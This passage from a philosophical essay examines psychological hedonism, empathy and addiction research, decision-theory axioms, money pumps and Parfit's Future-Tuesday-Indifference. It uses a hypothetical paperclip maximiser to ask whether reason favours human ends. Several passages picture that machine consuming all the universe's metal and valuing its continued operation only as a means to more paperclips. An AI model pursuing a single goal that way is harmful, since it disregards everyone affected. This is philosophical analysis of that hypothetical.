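This is a fair criticism of many hedonists, but it doesn't show that hedonism is false or untestable. If people care about something only for the feelings it produces, that implies something about what they would choose if they could have the feelings without the thing itself. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He thought that we would want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. A futurist once told Eliezer Yudkowsky that pills would one day reproduce the joy of scientific discovery and be more fun than doing the science. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible but said he would make sure never to take them. He values both happiness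 and discoveries, and does not think that either reduces to the other.

A hedonist might reply that Yudkowsky finds the thought of the pill distasteful, and refuses it to be rid of the distaste. But taking the pill would presumably get rid of the distaste more thoroughly. She might say instead that the distaste causes his refusal, but then she has given up the claim that pleasure is his goal and is saying something closer to what Moore said about the port. Her best reply is probably that people are bad at predicting what they would do, and that many who say they would refuse the pill would take it if offered it. We need to look at behaviour to find out whether that is true.

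### Watching someone receive electric shocks

The psychologist Daniel Batson has spent decades trying to find out why people help. He hypothesises that empathy, by which he means feelings such as compassion and tenderness towards someone in need, gives people a basic desire for that person's welfare. The obvious hedonist alternative is that people help in order to stop the unpleasant experience of seeing someone suffer. Batson noticed that, on the hedonist account, people should be as happy to leave as to help if leaving is easy.

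In an experiment published by Batson and his colleagues in 1981, 44 female students each watched what they took to be a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, doing a task while she received electric shocks at random intervals. Elaine was really an actor on videotape. After the second of ten trials, she explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked the watching student whether she would take Elaine's place. Half the students had learned that if they refused, they would have to watch the remaining eight trials, while the other half could leave. To vary empathy, the researchers gave each student a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, with values and interests either very similar to the student's own or very different.

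With eleven students in each group, these proportions agreed to take the shocks:

| | Free to leave | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the student (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine like the student (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

The low-empathy students behaved as the hedonist would expect. Most helped if they would otherwise have had to keep watching, and most left if they could. The high-empathy students helped even when they could leave, which is hard to explain if they only wanted to stop feeling bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, revised in 2025, reports that Batson's group found the same pattern in further experiments that changed the person in need and how escape was made easy or hard. The exception was a study in which the students expected shocks that were "clearly painful but not harmful", and even those who reported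 a good deal of empathy tended to leave when they could. That result shows that empathy has limits, but a person can want something for its own sake and still want more strongly to avoid severe pain.

The helpers may, though, have been worried about what other people would think. To test this, a team that included Batson asked students to read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student who was hoping to make a friend. The team told some readers to imagine how Janet felt and others to concentrate on her writing technique, then offered each reader a chance to spend time with her. Some readers believed nobody would know if they declined, because their replies went into sealed envelopes and Janet would not hear that anyone had been asked. Others believed that both Janet and the experimenter would know. Readers who had imagined Janet's feelings offered more time whether or not they thought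 others would know, so fear of disapproval does not explain the effect of empathy.

A hedonist has a better reply to the experiment with Elaine, which is that leaving the room ends the sight of her but not the memory. Students who felt for her may have helped because they expected the memory to keep troubling them if they didn't. In 2009, the psychologist Eric Stocks and two colleagues tried to test this by leading some participants to believe that they would soon forget what they had heard about a student in need. Those who felt empathy were still willing to help her, even though, if they believed the researchers, they had no troubling memories to fear.

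Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, judged that the tests up to that point strongly supported the empathy-altruism hypothesis. That seems right for the particular alternatives tested. But Batson's method rules out egoistic explanations one at a time, and a hedonist can always propose another. Some psychologists have suggested, for example, that when we empathise with people we come to see them as partly ourselves, which would blur the line between helping them and helping ourselves. A hedonist might also say that different students had different selfish motives, or that each had several. These explanations aren't absurd, but each one that fails makes it less reasonable to expect the next to succeed.

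Batson also tried to show that people have basic desires for the good of others, which is more than a critic of hedonism needs to show. Hedonism would be false even if people had no such desires, so long as someone wanted revenge for its own sake, or wanted great paintings to survive, or wanted to do her duty. These desires are neither altruistic nor desires for one's own pleasure.

### What evolution would have favoured

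Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson thought that Batson's experiments had not refuted hedonism, and in *Unto Others* (1998) they tried to disprove it with an argument about parents. Children die without care, so natural selection strongly favours parents who provide it. Sober and Wilson asked what sort of mind would lead parents to provide care most reliably.

A parent whose only basic desires are for pleasure and against pain will help her baby when it is in danger only if she notices the danger, feels distress, believes that helping the baby is the way to end the distress, and acts on that belief. If she feels too little distress, or finds that alcohol relieves it just as well, the baby goes without help. A parent who also wants her baby to be safe for its own sake may still help in these cases. Sober and Wilson concluded that natural selection probably gave us both kinds of desire,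 because a parent with both is more likely to save her baby, and a desire for the baby's safety should take no more resources to build than a desire for pleasure.

The argument does not depend on confusing everyday altruism with biological altruism, which means lowering one's own reproductive prospects to raise another's. A parent who cares for her own child usually improves her own prospects, so biologists would not call her behaviour altruistic, but she may still want only the child's good. As Tilley points out, a desire need not be for the effect that explains why it exists.

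The philosopher Stephen Stich objected that natural selection could also have made the hedonistic parent reliable by giving her an unshakeable belief that she will feel dreadful unless she helps her baby. Parents would then need no further desire. Sober and Wilson can fairly ask why evolution would produce this less direct mechanism, but evolution often produces indirect mechanisms because it can only modify what already exists. If pleasure and pain motivated early animals, the simplest change might have been to make a baby's crying very unpleasant. The evolutionary argument therefore gives some reason to expect that parents care about their children directly, and it refutes the popular idea that evolution must have made us selfish, but it is much weaker evidence than an observation of parents would be.

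Desires may also come from learning. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz point out that learning from reward is very ancient, found even in sea slugs, and that it can give an animal new desires as well as new behaviour. A girl whose parents praise her whenever she shares her toys may grow into a woman who wants other people to be happy and expects nothing in return. Piccinini and Schulz regard the origin of her desire as selfish, but still count the desire as a kind of altruism. If many desires arise like this, there may be much truth in genetic hedonism, and people who notice it may mistake it for evidence that pleasure is all we want now.

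### Wanting without liking

Some of the evidence comes from experiments on rats. Like human babies, rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet, and gape and shake their heads when they taste something bitter. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge uses these reactions to measure how much a rat likes a taste. In the 1980s, when most researchers thought that the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure, Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips as much as before when sugar solution reached their tongues.

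Berridge and his colleagues also did the reverse, raising dopamine activity in rats' brains with amphetamine. A cue for sugar then made the rats work much harder to get it, but they showed no more signs of enjoying the sugar when it came. Berridge concluded that the brain has separate systems for "liking" and "wanting". He puts the words in quotation marks because he means processes that can occur without conscious feelings or thoughts. "Wanting" in his sense is a cue-triggered pull towards something, and it need not involve any belief that the thing will be good.

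Robinson and Berridge used the distinction to explain addiction. On their theory, repeated drug use makes the "wanting" system over-sensitive to the drug and to things associated with it, such as a pipe or a particular street corner, while "liking" stays the same or declines. This would explain why some people crave a drug more even as they enjoy it less. Some addicts take drugs to escape the misery of withdrawal, as a hedonist would say, but many relapse months or years after withdrawal has ended, often when they come across a reminder of the drug.

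Berridge thinks that a desire of this kind can be irrational in a strict sense, which he reserves for wanting something that one neither likes nor expects to like. If I choose a meal that I wrongly expect to enjoy, I have made a mistake, but my choice is not irrational in this sense because it fits my expectation. In 2013, he and another colleague, Mike Robinson, published an experiment that seems to produce such an irrational desire in rats. The rats learned that a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea followed whenever a certain metal lever appeared, and they came to shrink from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies crave salt, a state these rats had never been in. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, although every earlier squirt had been disgusting.

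Berridge thinks the rats did not foresee that salt would now taste good, since nothing in their experience could have taught them that. If he is right, an animal can pursue something without expecting pleasure, which intrinsic hedonists deny. They might answer that such a "want" is more like a reflex than a motive, and that their theory covers only purposive acts. This reply is reasonable for a rat nibbling a lever, but less convincing for an addict who spends a day finding money, a dealer and a place to smoke, and who says truthfully throughout that he no longer enjoys smoking.

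Berridge's use of "irrational" doesn't apply to a paperclip maximiser. An addict's desire conflicts with what he expects to like, and usually with his other aims too. A machine that wanted paperclips and had no interest in liking anything would have no such conflict.

Some researchers still give pleasure a leading role. In *Darwinian Hedonism and the Epidemic of Unhealthy Behavior* (2019), David Williams uses psychology and neuroscience to defend a version of psychological hedonism as an explanation of why people overeat, smoke and avoid exercise. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia describes his theory, the brain has two motivational pathways, and only one of them is hedonic. The other, reflective motivation, depends on higher-order thinking and falls outside the scope of psychological hedonism. The theory may well be a good account of why people find it so hard to exercise, but it does not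 defend the claim that only pleasure moves us, because a person who goes for a run through reflective motivation is an exception.

### What pleasure is

Both sides have so far assumed that we know what pleasure is. Many philosophers, including Moore, have thought it is a kind of feeling. On this felt-quality theory, a hot bath, a crossword and a standing ovation all cause the same feeling, or at least feelings with the same pleasant tone.

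Critics reply that when they attend to these experiences, they find nothing common to them all. The warmth of the sun on one's skin and the smell of the sea are both pleasant but feel completely different. Defenders answer that the warmth and the smell are only part of each pleasure, and that another part, its pleasantness, feels the same in both. The dispute continues, and Lorenzo Buscicchi and Willem van der Deijl defended the felt-quality theory in a 2025 paper, *Clearing Our Minds for Hedonic Phenomenalism*. Heathwood also objects that the theory does not explain why pleasure and pain are opposites. Two sensations can differ without being opposites, as a middle C on the piano and an F sharp on the banjo do.

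Heathwood's own view is that a sensation is a pleasure because the person having it wants to be having it. A sensation is a pain because the person is averse to having it, and pleasure and pain are opposites because wanting something and wanting it not to happen are opposites. For a sensation to be a pleasure, the person must want it for its own sake. Someone who cleans a cut with alcohol may want to feel the sting because it shows that the alcohol is working, but the sting is not a pleasure. The person must also want the particular sensation while it is occurring. A man who longs for the sugary cereal of his childhood may find, when he gets a bowl, that he has lost his sweet tooth. He wanted that kind of taste beforehand, but he does not want the particular taste now in his mouth. Heathwood's final formula is that a sensation S, occurring at time t, is a sensory pleasure at t if and only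 if its subject desires at t, of S itself and for its own sake, that S be occurring at t.

Some philosophers object that nobody can want what she already has. Heathwood answers with the example of a miser whose dirty car is out in the rain. Asked whether he would like it in the garage, the miser says he wants it right where it is, because the rain will wash it. The philosopher Fred Feldman offers a harder case, in which a scientist who studies dizziness makes himself dizzy so often that he comes to want the feeling for its own sake, although it may be as unpleasant as ever. Heathwood replies that if the scientist really is attracted to the feeling itself, and not to what he might learn from it, then he likes it, and it is a pleasure for him even if that seems odd to the rest of us. He compares the scientist to people who love a vindaloo that others find painful.

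Berridge's results are a problem for this reply, because they suggest that an animal can be strongly drawn to something without liking it. A later paper, Heathwood (2019), *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, may help by distinguishing wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, which is being disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. If only genuine attraction makes a sensation pleasant, the joyless addict is no counterexample. But then we need to explain genuine attraction without defining it as the kind of wanting that comes with pleasure.

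The claim that people want pleasure means something different under each theory. If pleasure is a kind of feeling, people just happen to want it, and other creatures could have the same feeling and be indifferent to it. Some patients with brain damage do report pain that they don't mind. If Heathwood is right, people want the pleasures they are having almost by definition, since a sensation they didn't want would not be a pleasure.

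Heathwood's formula makes it true by definition that anyone who has a sensory pleasure wants it. It doesn't do the same for psychological hedonism, which claims that people want nothing else for its own sake. Heathwood extends his account to being pleased about facts, which he thinks consists in wanting something to be so while believing that it is. On that account, a mother who wants her son to be well and believes that he is well is pleased. But her desire for his health is part of her pleasure, so the pleasure can't be the reason she has the desire. This gives Butler much of what he wanted to show, though a hedonist could still say that she wants her son's health for the sake of some further, sensory pleasure.

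Heathwood's account also implies an a priori truth about a human motive, which premise 2 of the argument about paperclips seems to rule out. If he is right, we can know by thought alone that anyone having a sensory pleasure wants to be having it. But we can learn only from experience which sensations people enjoy, for example that they like warm baths and not nettle stings. A creature that enjoyed nettle stings would fit his definition just as well, so the a priori truth doesn't show that human tastes are more rational than others.

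### What the comparison with paperclips loses

If psychological hedonism is false, as it probably is, the argument about paperclips needs little change, since premises 2 to 4 apply just as well to a longer list of basic drives. But anyone who wants to show that reason favours human ends over paperclips must then defend more ends, and some of them, such as revenge, are harder to defend than freedom from pain. They also can't defend them all just by arguing that pleasure is good in itself.

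The defender does lose a neat comparison. If hedonism were true, human beings and the machine would each have a single kind of final end and would differ only in which one. People with many final ends can find that these conflict and give up one for the sake of the others, as a man might give up a feud because it is ruining his children's lives. A machine whose only final end is making paperclips has no other end to weigh against it. People and the machine therefore differ in how they can deliberate, but this difference would disappear if the machine had a second final end, such as making staples.

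Hedonism would threaten the comparison with the paperclip maximiser only if every possible agent had to aim at its own pleasure. No machine could then have paperclips as its only final end. A machine that made paperclips would either want them for the pleasure they gave it, and so have the same final end as us, or want nothing at all. But few hedonists have claimed that their theory holds for every possible agent, and the evidence about students, parents and addicts suggests that it does not hold even for us.

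## Consistency as the only test of an agent's ends

People with many final ends have to fit them together somehow, and many philosophers and economists think rationality requires nothing more of them. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), the philosopher John Broome calls people who hold this view moderate Humeans. Extreme Humeans think no preference can be irrational. Moderate Humeans agree that no preference is irrational on its own, but they think some combinations of preferences are. They think it is irrational to reject the means to your own ends, or to prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea.

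If moderate Humeans are right, the paperclip maximiser is not irrational just for wanting paperclips. We can only ask how consistent its preferences are, and decision theory makes that question precise.

### The four axioms

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated four conditions on preferences between lotteries. They used "lottery" to mean any prospect that gives each possible outcome a definite probability, such as an operation with a nine in ten chance of success. A certain outcome also counts as a lottery.

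We can write A ≽ B if an agent likes A at least as much as B, A ≻ B if she likes A more, and A ~ B if she likes them equally. [pA, (1 − p)B] is the lottery that yields A with probability p and otherwise yields B. The axioms are then:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She can compare any two lotteries. | For all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. |
| Transitivity | If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C. | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. |
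| Continuity | If she ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some p from 0 to 1, [pA, (1 − p)C] ~ B. |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of the same thing to two lotteries does not reverse her ranking of them. | If A ≽ B, then for any C and p, [pA, (1 − p)C] ≽ [pB, (1 − p)C]. |

Some of these axioms are controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether a rational person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Most decision theorists ask only that she could fill such gaps in her preferences without breaking the other axioms. Continuity is more plausible than it first looks. Many people say they would not accept any chance of death for $10, but they would presumably risk crossing a road to pick up a $10 note they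 had dropped.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a number, its utility, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. To find a lottery's expected utility, we multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

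The function u is her utility function, and we can work it out from her preferences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone likes Cardiff best for a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok must be 3/4. We could also set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, which would put Bangkok at 4, just as we can give the same temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Because the scale is arbitrary, we can't use these numbers to compare agents. Even if a paperclip's utility for the machine is a higher number than toothache relief's utility for a patient, it doesn't follow that the machine wants the paperclip more than the patient wants relief.

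An agent who satisfies the axioms acts as if she were maximising expected utility, but she need not calculate it. The theorem also puts no limit on which outcomes can have high utility. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) applies the same axioms to the goals of artificial agents, on the ground that "no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences". The axioms leave the choice of goal open there too.

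Suppose the paperclip maximiser can either make 100 paperclips for certain or try a new process with an even chance of yielding 250 or none. If its utility is the number of paperclips, it will try the new process, which has an expected utility of 0.5 × 250 = 125. A more cautious machine might have a utility equal to the square root of the number of paperclips. It would take the certain 100, because the square root of 100 is 10, while half the square root of 250 is only about 7.9. Both machines satisfy the axioms. So could a machine whose goal was to have as few paperclips as possible, or a nurse who wanted only to relieve her patients' pain.

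### Paying to go round in a circle

The usual argument for transitivity is that people with cyclic preferences can lose money by acting on them. Suppose Priya has an apple and £5. She prefers a banana to an apple, cherries to a banana, and an apple to cherries, and in each case she would pay 10p to swap. A stallholder trades her a banana for her apple and 10p, then cherries for the banana and 10p, then the apple for the cherries and 10p. Priya now has the apple she started with and £4.70. If they carry on, she will have no money left after fifty trades.

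Philosophers call this a money pump. Nobody has deceived Priya, and she wanted to make every trade, but she is worse off by her own standards. Moderate Humeans like the argument because it doesn't rely on any view about which fruit is worth wanting. None of her three preferences is at fault on its own.

Priya could avoid the loss by thinking ahead and refusing to trade. *Rational choice* therefore proposes a test for a whole sequence of choices. Any outcome that a person's choices could lead to must be one she would have chosen directly from all the sequence's possible outcomes. Priya fails, because she would never choose an apple and £4.70 if she could have an apple and £5. But someone with cyclic preferences could pass if she did not follow them to a result like that.

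People with several final ends can easily have cyclic preferences. A woman choosing a car might prefer the first to the second for its speed, the second to the third for its safety, and the third to the first for its looks. The philosopher Larry Temkin thinks that preferences like hers need not be transitive. Broome replies that "better than" is transitive by definition, so preferences that track what is better must be transitive too. The paperclip maximiser avoids the problem because it ranks every outcome by a single number, which makes its preferences transitive.

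### How people do on the test

People break the axioms even in simple choices about money. The economist Maurice Allais devised a famous example in the early 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of a hundred tickets and has to choose between two ways of being paid:

| | 1 ticket | 33 tickets | 66 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, option A | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
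| First choice, option B | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Second choice, option C | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |
| Second choice, option D | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B but D to C, and no utility function fits both preferences. If the utility of $0 is 0, preferring A to B means that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), after subtracting the 66 tickets' contribution from both sides. Preferring D to C means that it is smaller. These people violate independence, because the 66 tickets pay the same on both options within each pair and so should not affect the choice.

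The evidence about pain is more relevant here, since avoiding pain seems the most obviously sensible human drive. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to put a hand in painfully cold water. In the short trial, each student kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the researchers gradually warmed the water to about 15 °C. The extra 30 seconds were still unpleasant, though less so for most students. Some students did the short trial first and others the long one. All of them expected a third trial, and the researchers asked which of the first two they would like to repeat.

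The long trial included all the pain of the short one plus more, so nobody trying to minimise his pain should have chosen it, but 22 of the 32 students did. They had used a dial to report their discomfort during the trials, on a scale from 0 to 14. Among the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points as the water warmed, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a replication without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

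The students seem to have judged each trial by its worst and last moments, largely ignoring how long it lasted. Most remembered the long trial as less uncomfortable overall, although just over half correctly said that it had lasted longer. Patients' later ratings of a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, also depended mainly on the worst and final moments. Whether the procedure had taken four minutes or more than an hour made no significant difference.

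Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake, but by itself it doesn't break any of the four axioms. Someone who liked painful experiences to end gently, and was willing to suffer longer for it, could rank every possible trial consistently. The students' answers suggest instead that they wanted the less painful trial and were wrong about which one it was. Hume would have said that their judgment was at fault, not their passion. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people are bad at pursuing their aim of avoiding pain than that their preferences conflict.

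People's preferences about pain also change as the pain gets closer. Kahneman and colleagues believed that the students who chose the long trial would have taken a dry towel if offered one after 60 seconds, but did not test this. The psychologist Jay Christensen-Szalanski reported a clearer case in 1984, when he asked 18 women about pain relief during childbirth. About a month before the birth, and again in early labour, they preferred to avoid anaesthesia. During active labour, they became much keener to avoid the pain, and a month after the birth their preferences had shifted back.

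The axioms apply to an agent's preferences at a single time, so these women did not violate them by changing their minds. They may also have learned during labour how much it hurt, although that would not explain why they changed back. But a person whose preferences shift like this can lose money much as Priya did. She might pay a fee to cancel the anaesthetist, pay more to get him back, and later wish she had never called him.

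The paperclip maximiser would not choose a batch of 90 paperclips over a batch of 100 because the smaller batch ended well, or change its mind about paperclips as the moment of making them approached. If consistency is the only test, the machine does better than we do, partly because we have imagined it as perfectly consistent. Real machines may be inconsistent, and an imaginary person who cared only about minimising her own pain and never miscalculated would do just as well as the imaginary machine.

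### Maurice's holiday

Some people whose preferences seem cyclic are being sensible. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A host offers her guest two pieces of fruit and keeps whichever one he leaves. He would take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But if she offers him both apples, he takes the small one out of politeness. He cares about not taking the bigger apple from his host, and the cycle disappears once we include this in the description of his options.

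Broome thought that this kind of redescription was a serious problem for moderate Humeans. His example is Maurice, who is choosing a holiday. Maurice prefers Rome to the mountains because mountaineering frightens him. He prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers the mountains to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering. If H is home, R is Rome and M is the mountains, his preferences go in a circle:

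H ≻ R, R ≻ M, M ≻ H

Maurice can reply that there are two ways of staying at home. One is staying at home having turned down Rome, which we can call H₁. The other is staying at home having turned down the mountains, H₂, which is the cowardly one. His preferences are then transitive:

H₁ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H₂

That seems reasonable for Maurice, but anyone can redescribe their options in this way. Priya can say that an apple she chose over cherries is different from an apple she chose over a banana. She likes the first sort of apple best, then cherries, then a banana, then the second sort of apple. On this description, she hasn't wasted her 30p, because she began with the sort of apple she likes least and ended with the sort she likes most. The people in Allais's example can likewise say that winning nothing is worse if they could have had $2,400 for certain. If every such redescription is acceptable,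 the axioms don't rule out any pattern of choices.

Broome suggested two ways of avoiding this result. We could treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could allow any distinction between outcomes, but say that reason requires people to be indifferent between some of them. Priya would then be irrational because she isn't indifferent between the two sorts of apple. But a Humean can't accept either proposal, since both imply that some preferences are irrational whatever else the person prefers. Broome concluded that a moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

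If Broome is right, defenders of the paperclip argument can't say that preferences can be irrational in how they fit together but never in themselves. When they call Priya irrational, they are relying on a view about which differences are worth caring about. We could ask the same about the difference between a billion paperclips and a billion and one. Broome's argument doesn't settle that question, but it makes the question harder to dismiss for someone who thinks cyclic preferences can be irrational.

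### Replies to Broome

The philosopher James Dreier replied that Maurice must care about a difference, not just point it out, to escape the cycle. If Maurice had not noticed that his preferences went in a circle, or had noticed but did not mind turning down the mountains, he would be irrational. Dreier's test is whether Maurice would prefer staying at home after turning down Rome (H₁) to going mountaineering (M). This allows a Humean to criticise Priya, who presumably doesn't care which fruit she turned down, without saying that it would be wrong to care.

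Maurice could never face the choice Dreier describes, though, because if mountaineering is available, staying at home means turning it down. This is a problem for Humeans who think that a preference is just a disposition to choose. But most philosophers think of preferences as judgments that explain people's choices, and Maurice can judge that one thing is better than another even if he could never choose between them.

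Mamou objects that Dreier's test gives the wrong result for Mauricette, who has the same cycle of preferences for a different reason. She loves skiing and loves Rome even more, but she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home. She seems as reasonable as Maurice, but nothing in her story suggests that she prefers H₁ to M, because the relevant difference is between two ways of visiting Rome. Dreier could extend his test to cover every comparison of this kind, though Mamou thinks it would then demand too much of people.

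Mamou's own reply is that decision theory doesn't determine how to describe a choice. It starts from a description assumed to include everything the agent cares about. Maurice can say that cowardice matters to him or that it doesn't, but not both, and in each case it is clear whether his preferences are transitive. Choosing between the descriptions would require a separate theory. Mamou is probably right about decision theory, but Broome could raise his objection again about the separate theory, and Mamou accepts that an argument against Humeans might succeed there.

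The philosopher Richard Bradley makes a better reply in *Rationality*, a chapter from a 2015 draft of his book on decision theory. He agrees with Broome that consistency can't constrain people unless they must be indifferent to some differences. But he thinks people's own values can supply these requirements, so reason does not have to. A teacher who is committed to treating her pupils impartially can't excuse a cycle in her preferences by saying one pupil is her nephew. Bradley accepts that a person with very strange values may still be rational, even one who doesn't mind pain if it falls on a future Tuesday.

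This reply works well for the paperclip maximiser, which cares only about the number of paperclips and so must be indifferent between any two outcomes that contain the same number. It can't avoid a cycle by treating 100 paperclips chosen over 90 as a different outcome from 100 paperclips chosen over 110. But if it came to care about what it had turned down, Bradley could not say that the new concern was irrational. His view allows us to criticise agents for failing to live by their own values, but it does not identify any pattern of choices that is irrational for every agent. That is close to what Broome said a Humean would have to concede.

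Some theorists readily concede this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, they treat expected utility theory as a way of organising what we know about an agent's beliefs and desires, not as a standard she could fail to meet. If they are right, the machine isn't more rational than the students with their hands in cold water, because the theory doesn't test the rationality of either.

### Nozick's further conditions

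Nozick wanted to go a little further than Hume without listing the ends people ought to have. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he kept the usual axioms and added conditions on rational preferences, many of which concern an agent's attitudes to her own preferences.

One condition rules out certain conflicts between wanting something and wanting to want it. A smoker who prefers to smoke but wishes she did not have this preference fails to meet it. The paperclip maximiser meets it because it would make fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them, so it prefers to go on wanting them.

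Nozick also thought that a rational person would want to be able to make choices, and so would want to be alive, unless she had a particular reason not to. A critic could object that someone who preferred death and had no other preferences would lose nothing she cared about by dying. Even if Nozick is right, the machine again passes, because it can make more paperclips if it keeps running. If it used up all the other metal in the universe and then turned itself into paperclips, it would have a reason for doing so, because this would make a last few thousand.

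Nozick proposed a further condition, that a rational person's preferences should survive her learning what caused them. A man might discover that he wants to be a surgeon only because his father once laughed at the idea, and find that he no longer wants to be one. The paperclip maximiser might discover that it wants paperclips only because a programmer happened to pick them as an example. It would still meet the condition, because giving up its goal would lead to fewer paperclips. A fanatic who judges everything by his cause, including how he came to believe in it, meets the condition for the same reason.

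Nozick's conditions therefore count against many human preferences but hardly at all against the machine's. He could have excluded the machine by requiring that rational preferences come from a process that tends to make people want things worth wanting. But then he would have needed to say which things are worth wanting.

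## Parfit's argument that some preferences about pain are irrational

Parfit thought that some preferences are irrational because of what they are about, not just because they conflict with a person's other attitudes. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he described someone who wants to avoid pain, as nearly everyone does, but makes one exception.

### The man who ignores Tuesdays

The man in the example cares a great deal about the quality of his future experiences, and he cares equally about every day except Tuesday. He is indifferent to any pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday, so he would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. Parfit called this attitude Future-Tuesday-Indifference.

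Parfit then ruled out the obvious explanations. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt much more. He accepts that he will be the one suffering, as he would be on Wednesday. He knows that "Tuesday" is an arbitrary name in a conventional calendar, and he has no religious or other belief that would justify ignoring pain on that day. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. Parfit accepted that people can sensibly choose the worse of two pains, for example as a penance or to toughen themselves, but this man has no such purpose. He prefers the agony only because it will be on a Tuesday, and Parfit thought this was no reason to prefer it.

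The case supports a short argument:

1. If all of a person's reasons depend on what he wants, the man's preference is not irrational.
2. The man's preference is irrational.
3. So some reasons do not depend on what a person wants.

In 1984, Parfit's immediate target was Hume's claim that a desire is unreasonable only if it involves a mistake about the facts or about means. In his later paper on rationality and reasons, he argued more directly against the view that desires provide all our reasons. He argued that, on this view, someone who chooses agony tomorrow to avoid mild pain now may be doing nothing contrary to reason.

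Premise 1 looks safe if consistency is the only test. The man's preferences on any given Monday can satisfy all four axioms of expected utility theory, because the axioms allow a utility function that gives no weight to Tuesday's pain. But his preferences change over time. On Monday he would pay to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and just after midnight he would pay more to move it back. A Humean might therefore say that he seems irrational because his preferences conflict over time, not because he treats Tuesday's pain differently.

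Another of Parfit's examples avoids this problem. A man cares greatly about everyone who lives less than a mile from his home and very little about anyone further away. He gives generously after a flood three-quarters of a mile away and nothing after one a mile and a quarter away. He does this because he really does care less about the more distant victims, not as a policy for limiting his donations. His preferences need not change over time, but Parfit thought they were irrational too. This verdict is less compelling, because many people would call the man callous or peculiar before they called him irrational. Some of the force of the Tuesday case may well come from that man's conflict with himself.

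We may also wonder how much we can learn from someone so bizarre, but Parfit answered that the man's attitude is a cruder version of a common one. Many people put off a pain for a few weeks even though they know it will then be worse, and many writers call this bias towards the near irrational. Parfit imagined someone who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. This person would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months' time over two weeks of pain in eleven months' time. Parfit thought that caring gradually less about more distant pain may be defensible, but that it is hard to believe a pain could matter half as much because it comes in week 53 instead of week 52.

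### Street's defence of the indifferent man

The philosopher Sharon Street rejected premise 2 in her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. Walden explains that, in her view, what a person has reason to do depends on the values he starts with. If the man can remain indifferent to Tuesday's pain coherently and with full self-awareness, he has no reason to avoid it. Street thinks he seems less obviously irrational once we imagine him in detail. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Richard Yetter Chappell describes Street's two ways of doing this and objects to her defence.

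On one reading, the man is indifferent only to future Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes, he starts to care, and he bitterly regrets booking the operation. On other days he arranges for his Tuesday self to suffer, and on Tuesdays he tries to undo the arrangements. It is almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. This makes the case hard to judge, because we may be reacting to how he treats this other person rather than to a failure of reason.

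On the other reading, the man is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even on Tuesdays. Street imagines a creature, Indy, who has evolved to feel detached from pain on one day in seven, like a Buddhist monk who stays calm while walking on hot coals. Indy's choice of the Tuesday operation no longer looks mad, since he won't suffer from it in the ordinary way.

But Indy differs from the man Parfit described, who minds pain on Tuesdays in the normal way. Chappell adds that Indy prefers pains that won't make him suffer, as most of us would, and for him these happen to come on Tuesdays. He isn't really responding to the day of the week. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding his pain.

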